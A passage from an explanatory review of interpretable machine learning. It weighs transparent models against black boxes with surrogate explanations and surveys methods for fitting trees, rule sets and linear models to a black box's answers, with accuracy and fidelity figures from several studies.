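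Rudin also objects to measuring the gap on a fixed data set. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were collected. Fixing these improved performance significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

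### The case for keeping the black box

Rudin writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. Her experience is broad, but it is one researcher's and comes mostly from tables of meaningful features. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw data such as pixels and sound. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the typical head of a blue jay, and are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. Whether a transparent model would be less accurate has to be determined for each task.

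A defendant, a journalist or a regulator can't replace a company's model with a rule list, but may be able to fit a twin to its answers. ProPublica was in this position. Fitting a twin requires enough of those answers, and Rudin notes that outsiders may be unable to query a proprietary model at all. She proposes a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate transparent model exists. She concedes that such a rule could drive companies away if legislators applied it too broadly. Under a weaker version, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since it requires only a measurement that a careful builder would make anyway.

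Another reply is that an inexact explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They argue that approximate explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a black box, meaning some ability to predict how its output would change with the input, and cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. They also cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its output than when it gave the output alone. Highlighting is not a twin, and they also list studies in which explanations didn't help or made decisions worse. But the radiology result counts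 against the view that an explanation must replicate the black box to be useful.

One of Rudin's own examples supports this reply. Researchers noticed that a neural network was using the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which describes the type of machine, not the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that a transparent model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. A rough summary of a model is enough to reveal that it depends on something clearly irrelevant.

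*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations with idealised scientific models, which help people understand the world even though they are strictly false. On this view, an explanation can be approximate if users know where it departs from the black box. The paper adds that a transparent model also simplifies the world, so anyone who accepts that simplification should accept a twin's simplification of another model. The analogy fails when a person wants the reason for a decision. A transparent model used to refuse a loan may be wrong about whether the applicant will repay, but it still shows the true reason for the refusal, whereas a twin can be wrong about both repayment and the reason.

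*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a more modest position that fits the evidence better. It concludes that explanations of a black box can provide objectual understanding but not explanatory understanding. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the items in a domain are connected, even if only probabilistically. Explanatory understanding is knowing why something happened. An auditor who wants an outline of a bank's lending pattern needs only objectual understanding, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused her needs explanatory understanding.

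### How large the accuracy gap is

The older evidence mostly favours simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a widely used collection of data sets. The paper advises starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then adding complexity gradually and measuring the gain at each step.

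Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, come closest to a direct test of Rudin's advice. To measure how much of a black box an explanation conveys, they tried to rebuild the black box's predictions from the explanation alone. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real data sets and several artificial ones, with 20 random splits into training and test cases. They then applied four explanation methods. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects produce a curve for each feature that shows how the prediction changes with its value. SHAP and LIME explain individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged the feature contributions of cases with similar values to get curves from these methods too. To predict a new case, they read each feature's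 effect off its curve and added the effects up. They fitted only the overall level, so that the score would reflect the explanation and not the performance of another learning algorithm.

They also compared the rebuilt predictors with models trained directly on the true answers. One was an additive model, which gives each feature its own smooth curve and adds up the results, so people can read it one curve at a time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC applies only to classification, so these results cover eight of the 13 real data sets.

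| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the true answers | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the true answers | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box ranks 917 correctly and the additive model 900. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the transparent model is meaningfully less accurate, while the best explanations convey nearly as much about the task as the transparent model does. They say their results lean against Rudin's position and towards an accurate black box with explanations, but don't settle the debate. They add that a measure of fidelity can't capture other considerations, such as whether people can contest a decision.

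The figures support a weaker conclusion, that a builder would lose little by using the additive model alone, judged by Selbæk and Hammer's standard. The loss would be 0.017, which is less than the 0.022 gap between the black box and the predictor rebuilt from its SHAP explanation, a gap they call small.

The explanations also leave out interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, because all of the rebuilt predictors are additive. For instance, a large debt might matter only when income is low. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage over the additive model to these interactions. The black box is therefore likely to beat the transparent model on the cases that an additive explanation describes worst. Across the 13 real data sets, the SHAP predictor had an $R^2$ of about 0.80 against the black box's own scores, so it missed about a fifth of their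 variation.

The average of 0.917 also hides differences in both directions. A builder would choose the best of the four black boxes for the task, which could widen the gap, and could also try other transparent models, which could narrow it. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), which presents a neural network meant to be readable, reports results for seven data sets separately. It uses macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that are right with the share of the class's true members that the model finds. The black box in the table is XGBoost, a popular system of boosted decision trees.

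| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
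| Acceptability of cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

The better of the two simple models comes within 0.015 of XGBoost on customer churn and credit risk, but falls 0.19 short on gestures. The choice of simple model matters for credit risk, where logistic regression does well and the tree does not.

XNNTab closes much of the gap, but it is less readable than its label suggests. It breaks a neural network's internal signals into separate features, describes each with a short rule, and adds up the features to reach a decision. Explaining one decision takes about three rules for spam, 29 for income and 115 for forest cover. The rules are also approximate. The rule for the most common feature in the income data covers 76% of the training cases that strongly activate that feature. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that describing features with rules is an after-the-fact explanation, so Rudin's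 objection to twins applies to part of their model.

The choice also depends on how hard the builder has looked for a transparent model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 transparent methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for classification, on 216 real data sets. They tuned every method on every data set and limited trees to a depth of six. The methods for predicting numbers had a clear ranking, led by explainable boosting machines (additive models that can also include some interactions) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The 79 classification tasks produced no stable ranking. Explainable boosting machines had a slight edge, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped. No property of the data that Billa and colleagues measured, including size and class balance, reliably predicted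 which method would do best.

Billa and colleagues included no black box, so their results don't measure the gap between transparent and black-box models. The results do show that the failure of one decision tree is poor evidence that a classification task needs a black box. Billa and colleagues advise training several transparent models and comparing them, which takes computing time. An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long to train as the standard method, and produced much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy.

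Language models have recently made the search easier. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe CLIPPER, a system that prompts a language model to write a classifier one rule at a time. From up to 100 labelled examples, the model writes a rule as a short piece of code. CLIPPER scores the rule on all the training data and keeps it if it helps. Before requesting the next rule, it gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong. The finished classifier typically has about five to 14 rules and makes its predictions without the language model. A training run with an inexpensive model costs about four cents.

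On tabular data, CLIPPER's gains over conventional rule learning are small. With 1,200 training examples, its average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional algorithm that saw the same samples. With 2,000 examples, the conventional algorithm did better when it could use all of them. On five text tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a review is positive, CLIPPER cut the error from 26.0% to 16.4% with 750 examples, even when both methods could only test whether particular words were present. Part of the advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories in the tables with meaningless codes, the error rose by 1.1 percentage points.

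These comparisons are with other rule learners, so they don't show how close CLIPPER comes to a black box. But they weaken one practical reason for keeping a black box, which is that transparent models take expertise and effort to build and many organisations lack people who can do it. Rudin lists this among the obstacles to her proposal.

### The choice in counts

Suppose a black box makes 10,000 decisions and is right on 90% of them, while the best available transparent model is right on 89%. Using the transparent model alone means 1,100 errors instead of 1,000, but every decision comes with its true reason. Keeping the black box and adding a twin with 92% fidelity avoids the 100 extra errors, but 800 decisions are then explained by a model that gave a different answer.

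An error and a mismatched explanation are different harms, so the comparison needs an exchange rate. Let $g$ be the accuracy gap, $F$ the fidelity and $s$ the share of people who need an explanation. If those people are typical of all cases, the black box with a twin is the better choice when

$$g \times (\text{cost of an error}) > s\,(1-F) \times (\text{cost of a mismatched explanation})$$

If everybody needs an explanation, the black box with a twin is the better choice only if an error is more than eight times as bad as a mismatched explanation. If only one person in ten asks, 80 people get a mismatched explanation, and the black box is the better choice even if an error is slightly less bad than a mismatch. But people who ask are probably more likely to have been misclassified by the black box, and twins tend to match it worst on those cases.

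The operator can find the 800 mismatches by comparing the two models' answers, and can tell those people that no explanation is available. That may be acceptable for an internal audit, but not where the law entitles every refused applicant to a reason. Some of the other 9,200 explanations may also be wrong, because the twin may have reached the same answer from different features. If that happens in a tenth of those cases, another 920 explanations are wrong, and comparing answers won't reveal them.

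In practice the gap can be much larger. On the car data, letting Lal and Mithal's tree decide instead of their network would add only 20 errors per 10,000 decisions, while keeping the tree as a twin would leave 490 mismatched explanations. If people can read that tree, there is little reason to keep the network. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, however, the network clearly outperformed an ordinary linear model, so an insurer that gave up the network would get worse predictions.

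The transparent model is therefore the better choice when the measured gap is small, when each person is owed the actual reason, or when the decision-maker has to combine the model's output with facts outside the data. The model doesn't always have to be small. Rudin describes rule sets in which any one rule is enough to refuse a loan. Such a set could contain hundreds of rules, but a refused applicant would need to see only the one that applied, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts.

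A black box with a twin makes more sense when several well-tuned transparent models have clearly fallen short, when errors have serious consequences, or when the person who wants the explanation cannot change the model. It also makes more sense if people will use the twin only to look for broad patterns and suspicious features, because a few hundred mismatches then matter little.

### Hybrids that divide the cases

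A builder can also use a hybrid, in which a transparent model decides the cases it handles well and passes the rest to the black box. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) does this with two short sets of rules. A case that satisfies a rule in the first set gets a "yes", one that satisfies a rule in the second gets a "no", and the rest go to the black box. The main difference from a twin is that when a rule decides a case, that rule is the actual reason for the decision, whatever the black box would have answered.

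The training algorithm looks for rules that balance three aims. In outline, it minimises

$$\text{error} + \theta_1 \times \text{complexity of the rules} - \theta_2 \times \text{transparency}$$

where error is the share of all cases that the combined system gets wrong, and transparency is the share that the rules decide. With $\theta_2$ set to 0.01 and the complexity unchanged, the algorithm accepts one extra error for every 100 cases that it moves from the black box to the rules. A very large $\theta_2$ gives all the cases to the rules, and a very large $\theta_1$ removes the rules and leaves only the black box.

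By varying these settings, a builder can plot accuracy against transparency, from the black box alone at zero to the transparent model alone at one. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) draws such curves for several data sets. On one, about juveniles, accuracy rose slightly until the transparent model handled 80% of the cases, then fell rapidly. On two others, about coupons and police stops, accuracy declined steadily from the start as the transparent model handled more cases. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) argues that such curves let people measure and optimise the trade-off that Rudin calls a myth. Rudin and her critics can both be right, for different data sets or even for different cases in the same data set.

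If the rules decide 8,000 of 10,000 cases without adding errors, only 2,000 people still depend on the black box. A twin with 92% fidelity on those cases would leave 160 mismatched explanations instead of 800. But 92% is optimistic, because simple rules have already failed on these cases and a simple twin may do little better. At 80% fidelity, there would be 400 mismatches. People with unusual circumstances would also be the most likely to go without a reliable reason. Only someone with authority over the decisions can set up a hybrid, so it doesn't help an outsider who has to explain an existing black box.

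## Training a tree, a rule set or a linear model on the black box's answers

A builder who keeps the black box still has to make the twin. The usual way is to use the black box's answers as training data for a readable model:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the black box on them and record its answers.
3. Fit a tree, a rule set or a linear model to the recorded answers.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

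### The choices at each step

The black box's own training cases are the obvious inputs for training the simpler model. They are realistic, but a tree runs out of them quickly because each test divides them between two branches. If 400 cases divide evenly at every test, only 25 reach each node after four tests, and the algorithm has to choose the fifth test using those 25. The builder can generate any number of new inputs for the black box to label, but some may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The black box labels these too, and a tree fitted to many of them will partly describe how the black box treats cases that can't occur.

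The builder can train the twin on either the black box's decisions or its scores. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose estimated probability of default is above 0.5. If the twin is trained on decisions, applicants at 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled "refuse". Scores preserve the difference, which helps when there are few cases to train on. But a tree fitted to scores is built to reduce error across the whole range, so it may use a split to separate applicants at 0.70 from applicants at 0.95, all of whom the bank refuses, and fit the boundary at 0.5 poorly. If people will ask why the bank refused them, decisions are probably the better labels.

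Tree algorithms usually choose one test at a time. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, looks for the test that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. For classification, it often measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. Suppose 100 applicants reach a node and the black box refuses half of them. The impurity is $1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.50$. A test on debt sends 50 applicants each way, with 40 refusals on one side and 10 on the other. Each side has an impurity of $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$, so the test reduces impurity by 0.18. CART picks the test with the largest reduction, repeats the search in each branch and never revisits an earlier choice.

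A linear twin needs only ordinary regression on the black box's scores. To limit the number of variables, the builder can start with none and repeatedly add the most helpful one until adding another no longer improves the chosen criterion. Rule-based methods typically grow many trees and keep a few of the paths through them as rules.

The builder also needs a stopping rule. Common rules are a cap on the number of splits, a minimum number of cases in each leaf, a minimum improvement from each new split, and a statistical test of whether a further split is justified. When a tree learns from true outcomes, stopping early prevents it from fitting noise. A black box normally gives the same answer to the same input, so noise is a smaller problem and readability is the main reason to stop. Statistical tests are also less useful, because with enough queries even a tiny difference becomes significant.

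The fresh inputs for the final check should resemble the cases people will want explained. *ReasonX* estimates the fidelity of some of its rules by drawing 10,000 points uniformly from the region each rule covers. This works even where real cases are rare, but uniform draws ignore correlations between features, so the estimate can differ from the rule's fidelity on real cases.

### Generating inputs where the tree needs them

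TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) generates extra inputs at nodes that few training cases reach. Karim and Zhou (2015) write in *X-TREPAN* that the builder sets a minimum number of cases per node. If the minimum is 1,000 and only 120 training cases reach a node, TREPAN creates 880 more inputs and gets the network's answers to them before it chooses a test. The new inputs must satisfy every test on the path to that node.

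Other tree algorithms of the time finished one branch before starting the next, whereas TREPAN always expands the leaf with the largest potential gain in fidelity. Suppose one leaf receives 40% of all cases and its answer differs from the black box's on 5% of them, while another receives 10% and differs on 30%. Expanding the first leaf can raise overall fidelity by at most two percentage points and expanding the second by at most three, so TREPAN expands the second first. When the tree's size is capped, this order places the limited number of tests where they can raise fidelity most.

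The tests can combine several conditions. An "m-of-n" test passes when at least m of n conditions hold, for example three out of four. A tree limited to single conditions would need nine tests to express that example. The m-of-n test makes the tree smaller, but the reader has to check up to four conditions at a single node. Craven also developed a version of the method that tests one feature at a time.

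*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) took the idea of extra queries further. Its algorithm first estimates the distribution of real inputs by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Each component of the mixture is a cluster of cases within which the features vary independently. At every node of the tree, the algorithm draws a fixed number of new inputs from this distribution, limited to inputs that would reach that node.

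The independence within clusters makes these draws cheap. The tests on the way to a node confine each feature $i$ to a range from $s_i$ to $t_i$. Write $p_{ji}$ for the share of cluster $j$ whose feature $i$ falls within its range, which follows from the centre and width of the bell curve. If the cluster makes up a share $\phi_j$ of all inputs, its weight at the node is proportional to

$$\phi_j \prod_{i} p_{ji}$$

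The product is the share of the cluster that lies within all the ranges. The algorithm picks a cluster according to these weights and then draws each feature from within its range, so every input it generates reaches the node.

An older method, Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees" (1996), draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. It has to generate 100,000 inputs to keep 1,000 at a node that 1% of inputs reach.

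Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of draws per node grows, their tree converges to the one that the same one-test-at-a-time procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree may still match the black box poorly, and the theorem gives no figure for how many draws are enough.

They tested the stability of the trees on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features. They extracted ten trees, compared every pair, and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and the same threshold. With 2,000 draws per node, 52% of nodes matched, against 22% for the born-again trees. With 20,000 draws, the figures were 67% and 25%. Active sampling helps, but even with ten times as many draws, a third of the tests in the tree depended on which inputs the algorithm happened to draw, and someone who reads a single extracted tree can't tell which tests those are.

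The gains in fidelity over CART are smaller. Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity by the F1 score, treating the black box's answers as the correct labels.

| Data set | Black box | Active sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
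| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Active sampling also did better on six other problems, which involved predicting numbers or imitating a control policy. The largest gain in the table is on the smallest data set, which has 97 patients. Extra inputs should help most there, though a test set drawn from so few patients can't measure the gain precisely.

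A distribution in which features vary independently within each cluster describes patients only crudely, and could easily generate someone with a combination of diagnoses that doctors never see. Bastani and colleagues guarded against this by measuring fidelity on real, held-out patients. The forest was weak at predicting diabetes, with an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true diagnoses, so even a perfect twin would have been a poor guide to who is at risk.

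### A guarantee and its cost in queries

With TREPAN and active sampling, the builder learns the tree's fidelity only by testing it. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) calculate in advance how many queries are needed for a chosen fidelity. Their algorithm, TREPAC, guarantees that the tree is "probably approximately correct". This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (probably), the tree disagrees with the black box on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs (approximately).

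Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 10%, so that a tree is bad if it disagrees with the black box on more than 20% of inputs. A bad tree matches the black box on a random input less than 80% of the time, so the chance that it matches on 124 random inputs in a row is below $0.8^{124}$, or about one in a trillion. But there are many possible trees, and one of the bad ones might match by chance. Ozaki and colleagues count $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion, trees with three tests on the 22 features in their case study. The chance that any bad tree among them matches all 124 answers is therefore at most about 3%, well within the 10% allowed. If the builder finds a three-test tree that matches all 124 answers, its fidelity is very likely at least 80%.

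In general, when a tree has to match every answer, the standard formula for the number of queries is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible trees. Precision is expensive, since lowering $\varepsilon$ from 20% to 5% multiplies the number of queries by four. Confidence is cheap. With $\varepsilon$ at 20%, lowering $\delta$ from 10% to 1% adds only about 12 queries.

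A small tree rarely matches all of the black box's answers, so Ozaki and colleagues extended the theory to trees that disagree with the black box on a few of the queried inputs. The more mismatches the builder tolerates, the more queries the guarantee requires.

| Tests in the tree | No mismatches | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
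| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

One step in the published proof looks wrong. It puts the smallest permitted value of $m$ into a term that grows with $m$, which makes the requirement too weak. A direct calculation with binomial probabilities still confirms every number in the table, if one accepts how Ozaki and colleagues count the trees.

The case study used language models that fill in "she" or "he" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. The template allows only 360 different sentences. Six of the 16 settings in the table require more than 360 queries, so in those settings querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and given the exact fidelity. The method makes more sense when there are too many possible inputs to list, because the number of queries depends on the number of possible trees, not the number of possible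 inputs.

The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries, so a guarantee for random combinations of birthplace and occupation doesn't extend to the sentences people write. It also applies only if the builder finds a tree with few enough mismatches. In the case study, the trees needed at least ten tests to stay within five mismatches, and 18 tests to have none. TREPAN's targeted queries might find better trees, but they change the input distribution, and Ozaki and colleagues leave adapting the theory to that change for future work.

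### Exact copies

A random forest contains a finite number of tests, so a single tree can reproduce it exactly. One way to build this tree is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf records the forest's combined answer for the cases that reach it. Ten trees with four leaves each produce about a million leaves ($4^{10}$). The builder can delete contradictory paths, such as those that require income above 50,000 and below 30,000, and merge neighbouring leaves that give the same answer.

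Vidal and Ferry call this faithful compression. They cite a method that Vidal and Schiffer published in 2020, which produces a tree that always gives the same answers as the original model. Vidal and Schiffer called these "born-again trees", a name Breiman and Shang had used in 1996 for trees that can give different answers from the original.

Even the smallest tree that exactly reproduces a black box can be enormous. Suppose a forest consists of 21 trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature, and the majority decides. People can read this forest easily because they only have to count the votes. A single tree has no way to store a running total, so it needs a separate branch for every sequence of votes that could lead to a majority. If any combination of features can occur, the smallest tree that always agrees with the forest has 705,431 tests. For a forest of 11 such trees it has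 923 tests, and for a forest of three it has five.

The same problem affects neural networks. Lal and Mithal compile a small network exactly by using the fact that each of its hidden units is either switched off or a simple weighted sum of the inputs. In their toy example, a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from two colours and three sizes compiles to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big. On real data, their complete lists had 182 rules for the cars, 280 for nursery-school admissions and 2,064 for contraceptive use, all far fewer than the 12,802 for income. Exact compilation is practical when the black box has learned something simple, but the builder can't know whether it has before trying.

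A less ambitious option is to shrink the forest without turning it into a single tree. One method in Vidal and Ferry's survey reweights the trees, setting as many weights as possible to zero while ensuring that the smaller forest always gives the same answer as the original. Because there are too many possible inputs to check one by one, the algorithm finds weights that work for a short list of inputs, then searches for an input on which the two forests disagree. It adds that input to the list and repeats the process until no disagreement exists. Two methods from 2026 require agreement only on realistic inputs, or only on realistic inputs where the original forest is confident, which allows more compression.

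### Making the black box easier to follow

The builder can also change the black box so that a small tree matches it better. Lal and Mithal mention two techniques for doing this while a neural network trains. Tree regularisation favours networks that a small decision tree can approximate, and L1-orthogonal regularisation, which restricts the network's weights, has also led to smaller trees. In outline, training with such a penalty minimises

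$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{size of the tree needed to follow the network}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ favours networks that are easier to follow. The size of a tree changes in jumps when the network's weights change slightly, and standard training methods need a smooth quantity, so in practice the penalty has to be an approximation. The technique is open only to someone who can retrain the black box, and it may cost accuracy.

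If a small tree gives nearly all the same answers as the trained network, there is little reason to keep the network. The penalty is most useful when the network is still clearly more accurate than any small tree but has become regular enough for a tree to describe most of what it does.

### Twelve ways to simplify a random forest

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods that simplify a forest in different ways, using forests of 500 trees. They tested the methods on 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, in which they knew the formula behind the outcome, and on 67 real data sets, 28 with a number to predict and 39 with a class. As a reference, they also trained an ordinary decision tree on the true outcomes.

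| How the method works | Methods |
|---|---|
| Fits one linear model to the forest's predictions | LM |
| Fits a tree to the forest's predictions | OC-CART, CTree, MOB |
| Fits a tree with a linear model in every leaf | SLIM, GUIDE |
| Picks the most typical tree in the forest | MRT |
| Builds a new tree that uses variables much as the forest's trees do | ART |
| Selects rules from the forest's own trees | inTrees |
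| Grows a new forest on the predictions and selects rules from it | SIRUS, Node Harvest, RuleFit |

To make the sizes comparable, Mairhöfer and colleagues required most of the trees to keep at least 10% of the training cases in each leaf, which allows at most nine tests per tree. They measured how closely each method matched the forest's predictions, how well it predicted the true outcomes, whether it used the same variables as the forest's trees, how large it was and how long it took. In the simulations, they could also check whether a method had found the variables that really affect the outcome.

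No method led on everything.

| Aim | Best when predicting numbers | Best when predicting classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions (real data) | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART |
| Use the same variables as the forest (real data) | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Stay small | ART | ART |
| Predict the true outcomes (real data) | SLIM | inTrees |
| Find the real variables and avoid noise (simulations) | Node Harvest and inTrees | inTrees and ART |

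SLIM had the clearest lead, matching the forest's predictions best on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. The single linear model was among the best three on 14 of them but beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues still recommend the linear model where it performs about as well, because a reader then has to learn only one set of weights instead of one for every leaf.

For classes, the best method varied with the data. inTrees did best on average on the 13 smallest data sets and on the 13 with the most variables, CTree on the 13 with the fewest variables, and OC-CART on the 13 largest. Mairhöfer and colleagues don't claim to explain this pattern. Most of their results are ranks, and a method can rank first by a margin too small to matter.

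ART's trees had three or four tests in the numerical simulations and two to five in the others. Most other methods stayed below ten. SIRUS used 14 or 15 conditions, while medians were as high as 77 components for the linear model and 103 for Node Harvest. MRT takes a tree from the forest, so the builder can't control its size.

#### Close predictions from different variables

The methods that matched the forest's predictions often used different variables from the forest. In the simulations with linear effects, the linear model came close to the forest's predictions but used quite different variables. RuleFit did the same in a simulation where the class depended on a combination of two variables. In two simulations, MRT used the variables most similar to the forest's but made the least similar predictions.

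The way forests work accounts for at least part of this. One simulation had 100 variables, of which only five affected the outcome. At each split, the forest considered ten variables chosen at random. There was a 58% chance that none of the five useful variables was among the ten, in which case the tree had to split on a noise variable. Most of the effects of these splits cancel out when the forest averages its 500 trees. A twin fitted to the averages can therefore omit the noise variables and still match the predictions, even though the trees often use them. Similarly, if two variables are correlated, such as income and house value, a twin can use one where the forest uses the other.

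Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. In a simulation with eight real variables and 92 noise variables, the tree chosen by MRT used all 100 variables, while Node Harvest typically used seven of the real variables and none of the noise variables. Node Harvest therefore gives the better account of what drives the outcome. MRT is more useful for learning what the forest's trees contain. Someone auditing the forest might want to know that it splits on irrelevant variables, which Node Harvest would not show.

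The measure of shared variables is also a weak test. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods got a perfect score simply because they used both. Two models can share a variable but apply different thresholds to it or associate it with opposite predictions.

#### Practical limits of the comparison

Some of the methods are hard to use. For six of the 12, the available software can explain classes only in special cases or not at all. Node Harvest failed completely on 15 of the 28 numerical data sets. ART and RuleFit each exceeded a 24-hour limit on two large ones, although both typically took about a minute. The packages for inTrees, SIRUS and Node Harvest are no longer in R's main software repository, because nobody fixed problems that its checks had found. Mairhöfer and colleagues had to adapt the code for inTrees, the strongest method for classes.

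They also used the settings recommended in the original publications, or the software's defaults where there were no recommendations, without tuning the methods to each data set. Tuning could therefore change the ranks. They didn't let the forests' trees split groups smaller than 10% of the training cases, which makes the forests much coarser than usual and probably easier for a small twin to match. Their advice to fit several different kinds of twin and compare them seems safer than relying on the ranks.

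### Why a tree trained on the true labels belongs in the comparison

inTrees, which performed best for classification, takes its rules from the forest's trees but sets each rule's answer from the true outcomes, not the forest's predictions. In one simulation, which involved recognising digits among irrelevant variables, the reference tree matched the forest's predictions most closely, even though it was built without using the forest. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a twin has learned anything specific to its black box.

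An example in *ReasonX* shows how this affects explanations. The task is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The black box, XGBoost, is right on 85.1% of cases. A tree with at most three tests on any path, fitted to XGBoost's answers, has a fidelity of 92.1%. A second tree of the same depth, trained on the true labels, is right on 80.2% of cases.

For one person in the data, both trees correctly predict an income above $50,000, but they give different reasons:

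- The tree trained on the true labels relies on a capital gain above 7,055.5 and an age above 20.
- The twin relies on a capital gain above 7,073.5 and an education level of at most 12.5.

*ReasonX* treats the second rule as the reasoning of XGBoost and concludes that the two models rely on different features. The fidelity of 92.1% doesn't justify this, because the example doesn't include how often the tree trained on the true labels agrees with XGBoost. If all the figures come from the same test cases, the two accuracies are consistent with any agreement rate from 65.3% to 95.1%. The independent tree could therefore agree with XGBoost more often than the twin does, and its rule about age would then be at least as good a candidate for XGBoost's reason. Two good models agree more often than chance simply because both have learned the task, so correcting the fidelity for chance wouldn't settle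 the matter.

The condition on education is also easy to misread. It only records which branch the person followed. It doesn't imply that less education counts in favour of a high income, and people with more education may well reach the same prediction by another branch. At this person's leaf, the twin matches XGBoost on an estimated 99.4% of cases. The two models therefore nearly always give the same answer for people with large capital gains and less education, but this doesn't show that education affected XGBoost's answer.

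Lal and Mithal did measure the missing quantity. They report results for two more data sets, in addition to the figures for income and contraceptive use given earlier.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Fidelity of a tree trained on the true labels | Fidelity of a tree trained on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery school admissions | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Income | 85.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
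| Acceptability of cars | 96.2% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Contraceptive use | 64.7% | 82.0% | 93.6% |

Training on the network's answers made a large difference only for contraceptive use, where the network is right on fewer than two thirds of cases. On such a difficult task, the true labels look noisy whichever model is used, so two models trained on them separately can differ more. The network's answers follow a fixed pattern that a tree can learn. On the nursery data, the twin's fidelity of 98.4%, reported alone, would suggest that it had captured the network almost perfectly, but a tree trained without the network's answers did equally well.

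## Explaining a neural network by similar cases

Building a case-based twin mostly means deciding which past cases count as similar to the case being explained, because the twin has no rules or weights of its own to fit.

### Retrieving a case by its contributions

Kenny and Keane's answer, in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, is that two cases are alike if their features move the network's output by similar amounts. Their method is called COLE, for "contributions oriented local explanations", and has four steps:

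1. Train the network.
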